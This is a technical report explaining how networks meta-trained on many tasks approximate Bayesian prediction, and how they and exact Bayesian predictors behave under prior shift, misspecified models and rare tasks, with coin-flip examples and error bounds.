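# How meta-trained networks that approximate Bayesian inference behave outside their training distribution

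## How training across many tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

Meta-training means training one neural network on data from many different tasks, so that the trained network can adapt to a new task from a few observations while its weights stay fixed. A task is a single source of data, such as a coin with a certain bias or a curve measured with noise. Theory predicts, and experiments on small problems confirm, that such a network comes close to Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, which gives every possible task a probability before any data arrive. It revises those probabilities as observations come in, and it predicts by averaging over the tasks according to their revised (posterior) probabilities. The network's prior comes from the distribution of tasks used in training, called the training prior, rather than from an explicit formula.

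For most interesting priors, exact Bayesian prediction requires averages over possible tasks that are too hard to compute. Drawing random tasks from a prior is usually easy, so we can train a network on those tasks to approximate the Bayesian prediction. The approximation holds on average over the training prior, but people use trained networks on data that may come from a different distribution. How well it holds on that data depends on what makes the network approximate Bayesian prediction during training.

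### The training loop

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the training loop in four steps. The trainer first resets the network's memory, so that nothing carries over from the previous task. The trainer then draws a task from the training prior, such as a coin whose bias is a random number between 0 and 1. Next, the trainer flips the coin repeatedly, and the network predicts each flip from the ones before it. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each actual outcome, summed over the sequence. An outcome given a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and one given 0.1 adds 2.30. The loop then repeats with another coin.

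The input never includes the coin's bias. No constant prediction suits every coin, so a network can only lower its average loss by basing later predictions on earlier flips. The ability to adapt within a sequence, now usually called in-context learning, therefore follows from the loss and the variety of tasks, and the trainers do not have to build it in.

### Why the best predictor is a mixture over tasks

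Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave the theoretical account on which most later work builds. The core of it takes a few lines. Write p(τ) for the training prior and p(x | τ) for the probability that task τ produces the sequence x. An observer who watches the loop but cannot see the tasks meets each sequence with probability

ξ(x) = Σ p(τ) p(x | τ),

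where the sum runs over all tasks and becomes an integral when the tasks form a continuum. This ξ is the Bayesian mixture. Let q(x) be the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its step-by-step predictions. Its log loss, −log q(x), depends on the sequence alone and not on the task behind it. Averaging over tasks and then over their sequences therefore comes to the same thing as averaging over sequences from ξ. Now subtract the loss that ξ itself would incur as a predictor:

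E[−log q(x)] − E[−log ξ(x)] = E[log(ξ(x) / q(x))] = KL(ξ ‖ q).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with q when the data come from ξ. It is never negative and is zero only if q and ξ agree. So no predictor that isn't told the task can have a lower expected log loss than ξ, and any predictor with the same expected loss makes the same predictions.

What those predictions look like follows from the definition of conditional probability. Divide the probability of the history plus the next item by the probability of the history:

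ξ(next | history) = Σ p(next | history, τ) p(τ | history), where p(τ | history) is proportional to p(τ) p(history | τ).

The last expression is Bayes' rule. Suppose the training prior contains two equally common coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. Before any flip, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the second coin is four times as probable as the first, and the prediction rises to 0.68. After two heads, it is about 0.76. The 0.68 reflects uncertainty about which coin is being flipped. A network that minimises log loss on these coins has to output it, even though neither coin has that bias.

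The argument requires that the network can represent the mixture and that training reaches the minimum, as Genewein and colleagues state explicitly. Neither condition holds perfectly in practice. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) call the KL divergence that remains after training the amortisation error, and divide it into three parts by cause. The first arises because even the best weights for a given architecture may not reproduce the mixture, the second because the number of training datasets is finite, and the third because the optimiser stops short of the best weights. Larger networks reduce the first part and more synthetic data reduces the second, but neither a larger network nor longer training is certain to reduce the third.

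### Coins and Laplace's rule

The simplest case that one can solve completely is a coin whose bias θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A particular sequence of n flips with h heads has probability θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ for a known bias. Averaging this over all biases gives h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!. To find the probability that the next flip lands heads, divide the value for n + 1 flips and h + 1 heads by the value for n flips and h heads. Nearly everything cancels, and what is left is

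(heads + 1) / (flips + 2).

This is Laplace's rule. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips, 2/3 after one head and 4/5 after three heads in a row. The added 1 and 2 come from the prior, which has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail. Under a Beta(1, 5) prior, which favours coins that mostly land tails, the rule becomes (heads + 1)/(flips + 6) and the first prediction is 1/6. The prior affects the prediction less as flips accumulate.

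The same arithmetic applies to sources with memory. In a Markov chain of order k, the next symbol depends on the k symbols before it. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) derives the best predictor when the transition probabilities come from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. This predictor keeps separate counts for each pattern of k symbols and adds a constant to every count. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) arrives at the same counting rule for transformers, with Laplace's version as the case where the constant is 1.

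Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a vector of memory from step to step, on coin flips and found that it reproduced the predictions of Laplace's rule. Genewein and colleagues trained an LSTM and a small transformer on sequences of 100 flips from uniformly random coins, using 1,000 weight updates on 256 sequences each. They then reduced the networks' internal activity to its two main directions of variation. One direction followed the number of flips so far and the other followed the ratio of heads to tails, which are the two quantities Laplace's rule needs.

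### The first careful test

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory systematically on fourteen problems with known optimal solutions. Ten involved predicting coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice, or draws from exponential and Gaussian distributions, with two or three different priors for each type. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two levers with unknown payouts and must balance learning about the levers against collecting rewards. The best policy computes a score called the Gittins index for each lever from that lever's record, then pulls the lever with the higher score. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten LSTMs on each problem from different random starting weights.

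For the prediction problems, they fed the same observations to the network and to the exact Bayesian predictor, and summed the KL divergences between the two over the episode. In bandit problems, several policies can be equally good, so they compared the rewards that the network and the optimal agent earned instead. Over 500 test episodes, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents on both kinds of problem. The ten runs differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. This result is relevant to the second of the two conditions, because the derivation alone does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the mixture.

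Mikulik and colleagues also tested what happens when the first condition fails, by replacing the LSTM with networks whose input was limited to a fixed window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. Widening the window to the full episode nearly closed the gap on some problems, including the dice, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's.

A network can match the outputs of an exact Bayesian predictor but compute them differently. For coin flips, the exact predictor's state is just a pair of counts. To compare its workings with the network's, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if each state of the second can be mapped to a state of the first so that, given the same inputs, both pass through matching states and produce the same outputs. They trained a small neural network to do this mapping,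 once in each direction, and measured the errors in the mapped states and the resulting outputs.

Translation from the LSTM's states to the exact Bayesian predictor's states worked very well, so the Bayesian predictor simulates the network. Translation in the other direction sometimes produced wrong outputs, probably because the network keeps more information than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts and put the Bayesian predictor in the same state, but the LSTM may end up in two different states, and no map can translate the predictor's single state into both. Training doesn't penalize the network for keeping the extra information. Agreement in outputs is stronger evidence than a low error in the states, because on the bandit problems untrained networks often had state errors just as low. A random recurrent network already tends to give each history its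 own state.

In the NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), one referee wondered why anyone would expect a network *not* to be Bayes-optimal on such easy problems, and called the study mostly confirmatory. Another found the number of training runs "eye-watering" (the prediction networks trained for 10 million steps and the bandit agents for 100 million). The NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) doubted that problems with textbook solutions resemble the ones that matter. These are fair complaints about scope. The first referee also pointed out that Mikulik and colleagues evaluated their agents on the training distributions, and that the surplus information in the network's states might be harmless there but change its behaviour elsewhere. Of these criticisms, this one bears most directly on use outside training.

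### The same set-up in transformers and prior-data fitted networks

Research on recurrent networks, in-context learning and prediction from tables developed under separate names, so the shared structure is easy to miss. A recurrent network compresses the history into a memory vector, while a transformer keeps the history in its input and attends to it at every step. The derivation depends only on the probability q(x) that the network assigns, so it applies to both architectures.

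Much of the research on in-context learning uses regression, where the network receives input-output pairs and predicts the output for a new input. When the loss is squared error instead of log loss, the best prediction is the posterior mean, which is the average of the candidate functions' values at the new input, weighted by each function's posterior probability. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the expected squared error into two terms, the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap measures how far the network's predictions are from the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for an exact Bayesian, and it doesn't depend on the network.

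A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, is a transformer that takes a whole dataset as its input. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. The researchers repeatedly drew a synthetic dataset from the prior, hid some of the labels and trained the network to predict them from the remaining rows. Row order carries no information, so they left out the part of the transformer that encodes position. The loss again equals an expected KL divergence plus a constant, here between the network's predictions and the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution over the missing label under exact Bayesian inference. They tested the network on Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions for which the exact answer has a closed form, and its predictions were nearly identical to the exact ones. On a version with unknown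 settings and no closed form, the PFN came closer to the posterior predictive distribution than the two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

The method needs only samples, so the program that generates the training data is the prior. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this the method's main attraction, because a modeller can write any process, however complicated, that produces plausible datasets without working out its likelihood. The drawback is that nobody can compute the exact answer for such priors to compare with the network's. Hülskamp and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping a realistic generator for the table's columns and labelling the rows with a small random neural network, for which a long sampling run gives a good reference answer. A PFN that they trained from scratch came very close to this reference.

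A network could also score well by being a good general predictor, without being Bayesian under its training prior. *Universal priors* (2026) provides evidence against this explanation. It pretrained a transformer on a small set of possible data distributions, chosen so that the exact Bayesian estimator made sizeable errors on some of them. The transformer differed from the exact estimator by much less than the size of those errors, so it had learned to reproduce them too.

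This account applies less strictly to large language models. Genewein and colleagues regard them as implicitly meta-trained on an unspecified distribution of sources, and warn that limited data and imperfect optimisation may keep them from reaching the Bayesian ideal. Because their training prior is unknown, researchers cannot compare their predictions with those of an exact Bayesian predictor, so the firm evidence comes from the smaller networks.

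### Three ways to leave the training distribution

The results so far hold only on average over the training prior. More elaborate theory has the same limit. For example, *Learning to Infer* (2026) proves guarantees for trained networks that choose between statistical models, but these are also averages over the distribution of training tasks. A network can fall outside that average in three ways, none of which the derivation covers.

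The mildest shift keeps the same tasks but makes some more common than they were in training. For example, a network trained on coins with uniformly random biases might be used where nearly every coin lands heads 95% of the time. Hülskamp and colleagues show that, by the same KL argument, the best predictor is now the mixture under the new prior. The network does not switch to the new prior, because ordinary in-context learning relies on a prior that *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes as "baked into its weights". An exact Bayesian with the old prior would also predict less well than this mixture, but the network makes further errors on tasks that were rare in training and so had little influence on the loss.

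A task can also lie outside the support, the set of tasks to which the training prior gives any probability. A coin with a bias of 0.7312 is inside the support even if that exact number never came up in training, because the uniform prior covers it. But a sticky coin, which tends to repeat its last result, is outside. No weighting of ordinary coins can reproduce its behavior, so the exact mixture must predict it incorrectly, though this doesn't determine what the network does. The uniform mixture gives every string of 100 flips a positive probability, so a network with a KL divergence of exactly zero would follow Laplace's rule on all of them. But fifty heads followed by fifty tails has a probability of about one in 10³¹, so a real network could mishandle that string completely without any visible effect on its training loss.

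The third departure is in the form of the data, when sequences are longer than any in training or inputs fall outside the trained range. Hülskamp and colleagues group untrained dataset sizes with unseen tasks, because no reweighting of the prior covers either. The two are better kept separate when identifying the source of an error, because exact Bayesian inference still works on longer sequences and new inputs, so any failure there comes from the network. Laplace's rule works as well at flip 10,000 as at flip 10, and the formula for a Gaussian process accepts any input, whereas Müller and colleagues trained their PFN only on inputs between 0 and 1.

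Any claim about such failures requires assumptions about the network itself. Wakayama and Suzuki assume a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal weight. When the inputs come from a shifted distribution, their bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between the old and new distributions. Mikulik and colleagues provide limited evidence about longer episodes. They trained agents on episodes of 20 steps, and the agents still tracked the optimal predictions when run for 30. A referee asked whether the agents diverge after that, but the published plots stop at step 30.

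## What exact Bayesian prediction does when the prior is wrong

Part of a network's loss on unfamiliar data comes from its training prior alone, so even an exact Bayesian predictor with that prior would have it. The size of this part depends mainly on whether the true task lies inside the prior's support.

Suppose three exact Bayesian predictors see flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but don't know its bias. The first has a uniform prior over all biases. The second has a Beta(20, 20) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen 20 heads and 20 tails, so it favours nearly fair coins. The third allows only biases of 0.4 and 0.6, with equal probability. The table shows their predictions for the next flip when exactly 90% of the flips so far were heads. It also shows how much their total log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the bias from the start. Losses are in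 bits, and a 50–50 prediction loses one bit per flip.

| Prior | Prediction after 9 heads in 10 flips | Total extra loss | Prediction after 900 heads in 1,000 flips | Total extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.83 | 2.1 bits | 0.899 | 5.4 bits |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.58 | 4.5 bits | 0.885 | 29.3 bits |
| Only 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.59 | 4.2 bits | 0.600 | 327.5 bits |

After ten flips, the two-bias predictor does slightly better than the Beta(20, 20) predictor, so a short test would not show which has the more serious problem. After a thousand flips, the Beta(20, 20) predictor has nearly recovered, while the two-bias predictor is still losing about a third of a bit on every flip.

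### Tasks inside the support

When the prior gives the true task some positive weight w, the total damage has a simple limit. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum over tasks, and one of its terms is w times p(x | τ), where τ is the true task. The other terms can't be negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w p(x | τ). Taking negative logarithms gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log p(x | τ) + log(1/w).

The left-hand side is the Bayesian predictor's total log loss on the sequence x. The first term on the right is the loss of a predictor given the task from the start. The extra loss therefore never exceeds log(1/w), on any sequence of any length. It is at most 10 bits for a task with a prior weight of one in a thousand, and at most 20 bits for a task with a weight of one in a million. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* derives the same limit for the expected loss by summing the KL divergences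 over all steps.

Because the total extra loss is limited, the extra loss per flip must eventually shrink towards zero. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses a standard inequality to turn the limit on total extra log loss into a limit on the total squared error of the predicted probabilities. For a coin with a prior weight of one in a thousand, this implies that, on average, the prediction misses the true bias by 0.1 or more on at most about 345 flips, however many times the coin is flipped.

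A uniform prior needs a separate argument, since it spreads its probability over infinitely many biases and gives exactly 0.9 a weight of zero. Biases close to 0.9 predict almost as well, however, and together they do have positive weight. After n flips the data can only locate the bias to within roughly 1/√n, so any bias within that distance is good enough. The prior probability of this neighbourhood is proportional to the prior density at the true bias, divided by √n. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* uses this reasoning to explain a bound that holds for any number of continuous parameters. For a single coin with bias θ and prior density w(θ), the bound is approximately

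log(1/w(θ)) + ½ log(n/2π) + ½ log(1/(θ(1 − θ))).

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* traces the version for independent observations to a theorem from 1990. With the uniform prior and 1,000 flips of the 0.9 coin, the formula gives 5.4 bits, as in the table. Under the Beta(20, 20) prior, the density at 0.9 is about 0.00000002, which adds 25.7 bits. The total of 31 bits is slightly above the exact 29.3 because the formula omits a remainder that disappears only as the sequence grows.

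Only the density term depends on the choice of prior. Under either prior, the middle term grows by half a bit whenever the number of flips doubles, because the predictor has to learn an unknown bias. The density term adds a fixed amount that doesn't grow with the number of flips. It is also the reason statisticians who expect to know little about a coin pick priors whose density is nowhere close to zero. For example, *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) builds its exact baselines on a Beta(½, ½) prior, under which the predicted probability of heads is (heads + ½)/(flips + 1), or 0.86 after 9 heads in 10 flips.

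### A whole population of tasks

A deployed predictor usually faces many tasks, drawn from a test prior w′ that differs from the training prior w. The fair baseline is the mixture under the test prior, ξ′. Predicting with the training mixture ξ instead increases the average loss by KL(ξ′ ‖ ξ).

To bound it, imagine an observer who sees each task along with its data. This observer meets the pair (τ, x) with probability w′(τ) p(x | τ) under the test prior and w(τ) p(x | τ) under the training prior. The factor p(x | τ) cancels in the ratio, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over pairs is just KL(w′ ‖ w). An observer who sees only the data has less to go on, and discarding information never increases a KL divergence. Therefore

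KL(ξ′ ‖ ξ) ≤ KL(w′ ‖ w).

Suppose the coins' biases cluster around 0.9, following a Beta(90, 10) distribution. The bound on the total extra loss per coin is then 3.1 bits for a predictor with a uniform prior and 30 bits for one with a Beta(20, 20) prior, regardless of the number of flips. The extra loss approaches the bound on long sequences, because the frequency of heads then reveals the bias.

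A prior that is too broad hurts prediction much less than one that is too narrow. A predictor with a uniform prior loses at most 1.6 bits per coin on a Beta(20, 20) population, while a Beta(20, 20) predictor can lose up to 14.5 bits per coin on a uniform population. This is a good argument for training on a wider range of tasks than one expects the network to meet.

Li and Teng assume that no task is more than C times as common in use as in training, a condition that is easier to check. The KL divergence between the priors is then at most log C. Their theorem also allows for a network's own error, and when that error is zero, the extra squared error is of order log C. If all the test tasks come from a family that made up 1% of training, and keep the same proportions within it, then C is 100 and the extra log loss is at most about 6.6 bits per task. The bound depends on the family's total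 share of training, so the individual tasks in it can be arbitrarily rare.

In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) bound the loss per observation over T observations. Their bound contains the KL divergence between the true and assumed priors, divided by T, plus a statistical error from having to learn the task. In analysing deployed networks, Hülskamp and colleagues call this statistical error the context error and point out that even an exact Bayesian incurs it on any finite dataset. A gap between a predictor and an all-knowing oracle is therefore not evidence of a wrong prior.

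### Tasks outside the support

If the test prior gives any probability to a task outside the training prior's support, KL(w′ ‖ w) is infinite and the bound is useless. Jeon and Van Roy's result still applies, but with an added term for replacing each true task with one that the assumed prior allows. This term does not shrink as T grows. Hülskamp and colleagues' coverage error is a similar term for prior-data fitted networks, and it is zero only if the training prior can produce every test task.

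The two-bias predictor shows what happens to the posterior in such a case. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.4 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same number. After 9 heads and 1 tail, the odds in favour of 0.6 are about 26 to 1. After 90 heads and 10 tails, they are about 10¹⁴ to 1. The prediction is an average of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can never rise above 0.6. Once the posterior has settled, the extra loss on each flip is the KL divergence from the true coin to the 0.6 coin:

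0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits.

More flips make the predictor surer of 0.6 and do nothing to reduce this loss.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an informal argument for why the same thing happens in general. For any two tasks that the prior allows, each observation changes their log posterior odds by the log ratio of the probabilities the two tasks assign to it. By the law of large numbers, the average change converges to the difference between the tasks' KL divergences from the truth. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the task with the smaller divergence, even if both are far from the truth. Here the 0.4 coin is 0.794 bits from the truth and the 0.6 coin is 0.326 bits from it, so the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin double roughly every two flips.

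This explains why the error is a confident one. Bayes' rule rescales the posterior probabilities so that they add up to 1, and only the relative fit of the tasks survives the rescaling. A near-certain posterior means that 0.6 explains the flips far better than 0.4 does. It carries no information about whether 0.6 explains them well. (The raw probability of the data under the mixture does carry some, but the predictor does not use it.)

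Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set of tasks, but that this set may have more than one member and the posterior need not converge within it. For example, a predictor might consider only the biases 0.4 and 0.6 when the coin is actually fair. Both are equally far from 0.5, so the odds between them depend on the running difference between heads and tails, which fluctuates without bound. After 1,000 flips, the difference is typically about 32, which gives odds of around 400,000 to 1 in favor of one bias. If the flipping continues, the predictor will at some point become just as sure of the other.

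Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, later extended the result to very flexible models, such as priors over whole functions. They require enough prior probability near the closest distribution and a limit on the model's complexity, and these two conditions also determine how fast the posterior concentrates. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, showed by example that the first condition isn't sufficient by itself. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) notes that the distribution nearest in KL divergence is also the best single predictor under log loss, which makes it the natural limit for the posterior, but that the posterior fails to reach it in some linear regression problems. One should therefore normally expect convergence to the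 nearest task, but it isn't guaranteed for every prior.

*Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) states a guarantee that holds for every sequence, even one produced by a source outside the prior's support. The Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of any task in the prior by at most log(1/w), where w is that task's weight. The 327.5 bits in the table fit this bound exactly, since 326.5 come from the 0.6 coin's own shortfall and 1 comes from its prior weight of one half. The guarantee doesn't cover blends of tasks, which can sometimes predict much better than any of the tasks in them.

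### What a wrong model does to stated uncertainty

The same effects appear when the tasks have the wrong structure. Suppose the sticky coin repeats its last result 90% of the time. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, so the nearest ordinary coin is a fair one. A predictor with a uniform prior over ordinary coins settles close to 0.5 and loses about 0.53 bits more per flip than one that accounts for the stickiness. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) covers sources with memory like this one. Under its assumptions, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of the gap between two distributions) between the predictive distribution and the truth is eventually at most the divergence rate of the nearest allowed task.

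The posterior is also too narrow. Long runs make the fraction of heads vary about three times as much as it would for a fair coin, but the predictor assumes independent flips. On long sequences, its 95% credible interval for the long-run frequency of heads contains the true value only about 49% of the time. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) describes the general pattern. When the model is correct and data are plentiful, a 95% credible interval contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated samples. If the model is wrong, the posterior still centres on the KL-nearest parameter, but its spread no longer matches how much the estimate varies between samples.

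Jewson also distinguishes a wrong prior from a wrong model. The prior's influence declines as data accumulate, but more data generally can't correct a wrong model. Both count as prior mismatch in this report. The true data-generating process is inside the prior's support in the first case and outside it in the second.

A wrong model can still answer some questions correctly. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who assumes normally distributed noise can recover the correct regression curve even when the noise has another distribution. In the sticky coin example, the estimated frequency of heads is also right, and only the flip-by-flip predictions and the stated uncertainty are worse. Jewson reviews one common remedy, which is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1 so that each observation counts for less. With a power of one half, the two-bias predictor would need 200 flips to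 become as certain as it otherwise would after 100. It would still end up at 0.6, because this remedy reduces overconfidence but doesn't add the missing tasks to the prior.

### Surprising generalisations from mixtures

Before the posterior concentrates, averaging over tasks can produce predictions unlike those of any single task. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, used this averaging to explain behaviour that had seemed to go beyond the training data. They trained prior-data fitted networks on priors with a large but finite set of functions. This let them compute the exact posterior predictive distribution as a weighted sum and compare it with the network's output.

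In one experiment, every training function was a step, flat on both sides of a single jump. When the researchers showed the network points along a gradual slope, it predicted a smooth curve, as did the exact posterior. Many steps could have produced those points, and their average is smooth. In another experiment, the training functions were sine curves that differed only in their horizontal offset. When they showed it a sine of a different frequency, the network predicted a nearly flat line, as did the posterior. No single offset fitted the data well, so the posterior averaged over many offsets and the waves cancelled out.

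In one case, each training function was either a sine curve at some height or a straight line at some slope. None was a sloped sine, and earlier researchers had thought that transformers could not combine two families of functions. Given data from a slightly sloped sine, the network predicted a sloped sine. The exact posterior did too, by spreading its weight over several sines and lines. The networks in these experiments were small, and longer training brought their predictions closer to the exact ones, with diminishing returns.

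The same experiments show where such generalisation stops. Müller and colleagues extended the step prior to include downward jumps, then gave the network bump-shaped data, which rises and later falls. An equal mixture of one upward and one downward step would average to exactly the right shape. But the posterior gives that mixture almost no weight and predicts something much flatter, because each step fits part of the data very badly. Posterior weights measure how well each function fits all of the data by itself, so two functions get no extra weight when their errors cancel, and more data only makes each one's misfit worse.

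Their coin example makes the same point more simply. The prior allows biases of 0.3 and 0.6, and the real coin is fair. Fixed weights of one third on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6 would always predict exactly 0.5, and after a few flips the average prediction is close to that. But 0.6 is nearer to the truth in KL divergence, so its weight keeps growing and the prediction moves away from 0.5 towards 0.6. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds in favour of 0.6 are about 800 to 1. A Gaussian process given points from a step function behaved similarly. With 10 points its 95% interval mostly included the step, but as the number of points rose to 400 the interval narrowed around a curve that was too smooth.

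Müller and colleagues also found cases where the network's predictions differed from the exact posterior's. As they made the data less probable under the prior, the network stopped matching the posterior and instead copied the nearest points. When they gave a network only heads, its prediction did not change with the number of heads, although the exact answer rises with each one. The architecture caused this, because attention without position information averages over its inputs, and the average of identical inputs doesn't depend on how many there are. In one case the network did better than the exact posterior. With more data from the sloped sine, the posterior moved away from its good early prediction, while the network kept predicting a sloped sine. A network that predicts accurately outside the prior's support may therefore do so because it approximates its own posterior badly.

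### When predictions guide decisions

Predicting a coin flip doesn't change how the coin lands, but an agent that acts on its predictions affects what it observes next, so a wrong prior can keep it from ever seeing the data that would correct it. An agent that starts out convinced that a lever pays badly may not pull it often enough to find out otherwise. Agents that explore to learn have a related problem. A standard reward for exploration is the change in the agent's beliefs after an observation, and Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that this reward equals the true expected information gain if the agent's prior is the true one.

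Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measured how much reward such an agent can lose. Their main example is Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from the posterior at each step and takes the action that would be best in it. They compare an agent that has the true prior with one that has a wrong prior, over H steps in environments drawn from the true prior. Let ε be the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the average rewards of the actions in an environment never differ by more than B, the expected total rewards of the two agents differ by at most

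2H²εB.

In the proof, the two agents' posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average at any step, and so do their probabilities of choosing each action. Over H steps, the chance that their histories diverge is therefore at most 2Hε. An agent whose history diverges can lose at most B per step, or HB in total. Multiplying the two gives the bound, 2H²εB, which contains H² because each factor is proportional to H. For 10 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and priors that differ by 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10.

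The bound extends to other algorithms whose choices change only gradually with the posterior. It fails for an algorithm that takes a certain action whenever the prior gives that action any chance of being the best, since a tiny change in the prior can then completely change the algorithm's choices. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which Thompson sampling loses about H²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound, so any general bound must grow at least as fast as H². Their construction needs many more actions than steps, and the loss may be smaller in typical problems.

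This guarantee is much weaker than the ones for prediction. No agent can lose more than HB, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2H), which is 0.05 for ten steps. The uniform and Beta(90, 10) priors are more than 0.8 apart in total variation. Confusing them adds at most 3.1 bits per coin to a predictor's loss, but the bound doesn't usefully limit an agent's loss. The choice of prior matters less in very long tasks, because it is usually enough for the prior to give the true environment some small probability. Simchowitz and colleagues were concerned with short tasks, such as recommending articles on a news site that has only a few chances before the reader leaves.

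In one of their simulations, an agent had ten steps to choose among six actions whose rewards were correlated within two groups of three. Thompson sampling did clearly worse with a standard prior that treated the actions as independent than with the correct prior. Learning the average rewards from earlier tasks helped, but performance levelled off well below the best possible. When the agent also learned the correlations, it did almost as well as with the correct prior, although this took thousands of earlier tasks.

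## How small training errors grow on rare tasks

An exact Bayesian predictor never loses more than log(1/w) on a task to which its prior gives weight w, so it predicts well even on very rare tasks. A trained network only approximates that predictor, and its error can be far larger. Li and Teng proved that a network can match the exact predictor almost perfectly on average and still mispredict a rare task for thousands of steps. Training averages the loss over the training prior, so an error on a task that makes up a millionth of that prior may add only a millionth of its size to the average.

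### The bound for a single task

Li and Teng measure performance by the cumulative expected squared prediction error. At each step, they take the difference between the true probability of each outcome and the probability that the network gave it, square these differences and add them. They then average over the histories that the task produces and sum over all steps. For a task τ and a network q, this is

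S(τ, q) = Σₜ E[Σₐ (p(a | history, τ) − q(a | history))²],

where t runs over the steps and a over the possible outcomes. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the network gives heads a probability of 0.5, the error on that flip is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. The largest possible error on one flip is 2, which occurs when the network is certain of heads and the coin is certain to land tails.

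Let η be the network's KL gap, KL(ξ ‖ q), which is its amortisation error in bits, summed over the whole sequence. Li and Teng's bound for any task with prior weight w is

S(τ, q) ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. Without the η/w term, this is roughly the guarantee for the exact predictor.

The η/w term comes from the inequality behind the exact predictor's guarantee, ξ(x) ≥ w p(x | τ). Because of it, if the network departs from the mixture on histories that the task produces, the training loss includes at least a fraction w of that departure. The whole training gap is only η, so the departure on this task can't exceed η/w bits, which corresponds to a squared error of at most (ln 2)η/w. The exact predictor's own squared distance from the truth is at most (ln 2)log₂(1/w). Combining the two distances with the triangle inequality gives another version of the bound,

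S(τ, q) ≤ (ln 2)(√log₂(1/w) + √(η/w))²,

which is tighter when one of the two terms is much larger than the other.

Suppose the KL gap η is only 0.01 bits over a whole sequence and the task has a weight w of one in a million. Then log₂(1/w) is about 20, but η/w is 10,000. The first bound is about 11,000 and the second is about 7,560. The exact Bayesian predictor's error on the same task is at most about 14.

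### The guarantee on average

Li and Teng show that if the tasks instead come from the training prior, the network's average error exceeds the exact predictor's by at most (ln 2)η. For a gap of η = 0.01 bits, this bound is about 0.007.

The proof uses the fact that the mean squared distance from a set of points to any other point equals their mean squared distance to their own average, plus the squared distance from that average to the other point. Here the points are the predictions of the individual tasks after a given history, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Their average is the exact Bayesian prediction, and the other point is the network's prediction. Replacing the exact predictor with the network therefore increases the mean squared distance by exactly the squared distance between their two predictions, averaged over histories from the training prior. The weight w of any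 particular task doesn't appear in this increase. Log loss behaves the same way, with an average excess of exactly η.

The two results are consistent because a task with a weight of one in a million and an excess error of 7,000 adds only 0.007 to the average, so one such task can account for the entire gap. But the network can't have large errors on a large share of the training prior. With the same gap, tasks on which its total squared distance from the exact predictor exceeds 1 make up at most 0.7% of that prior.

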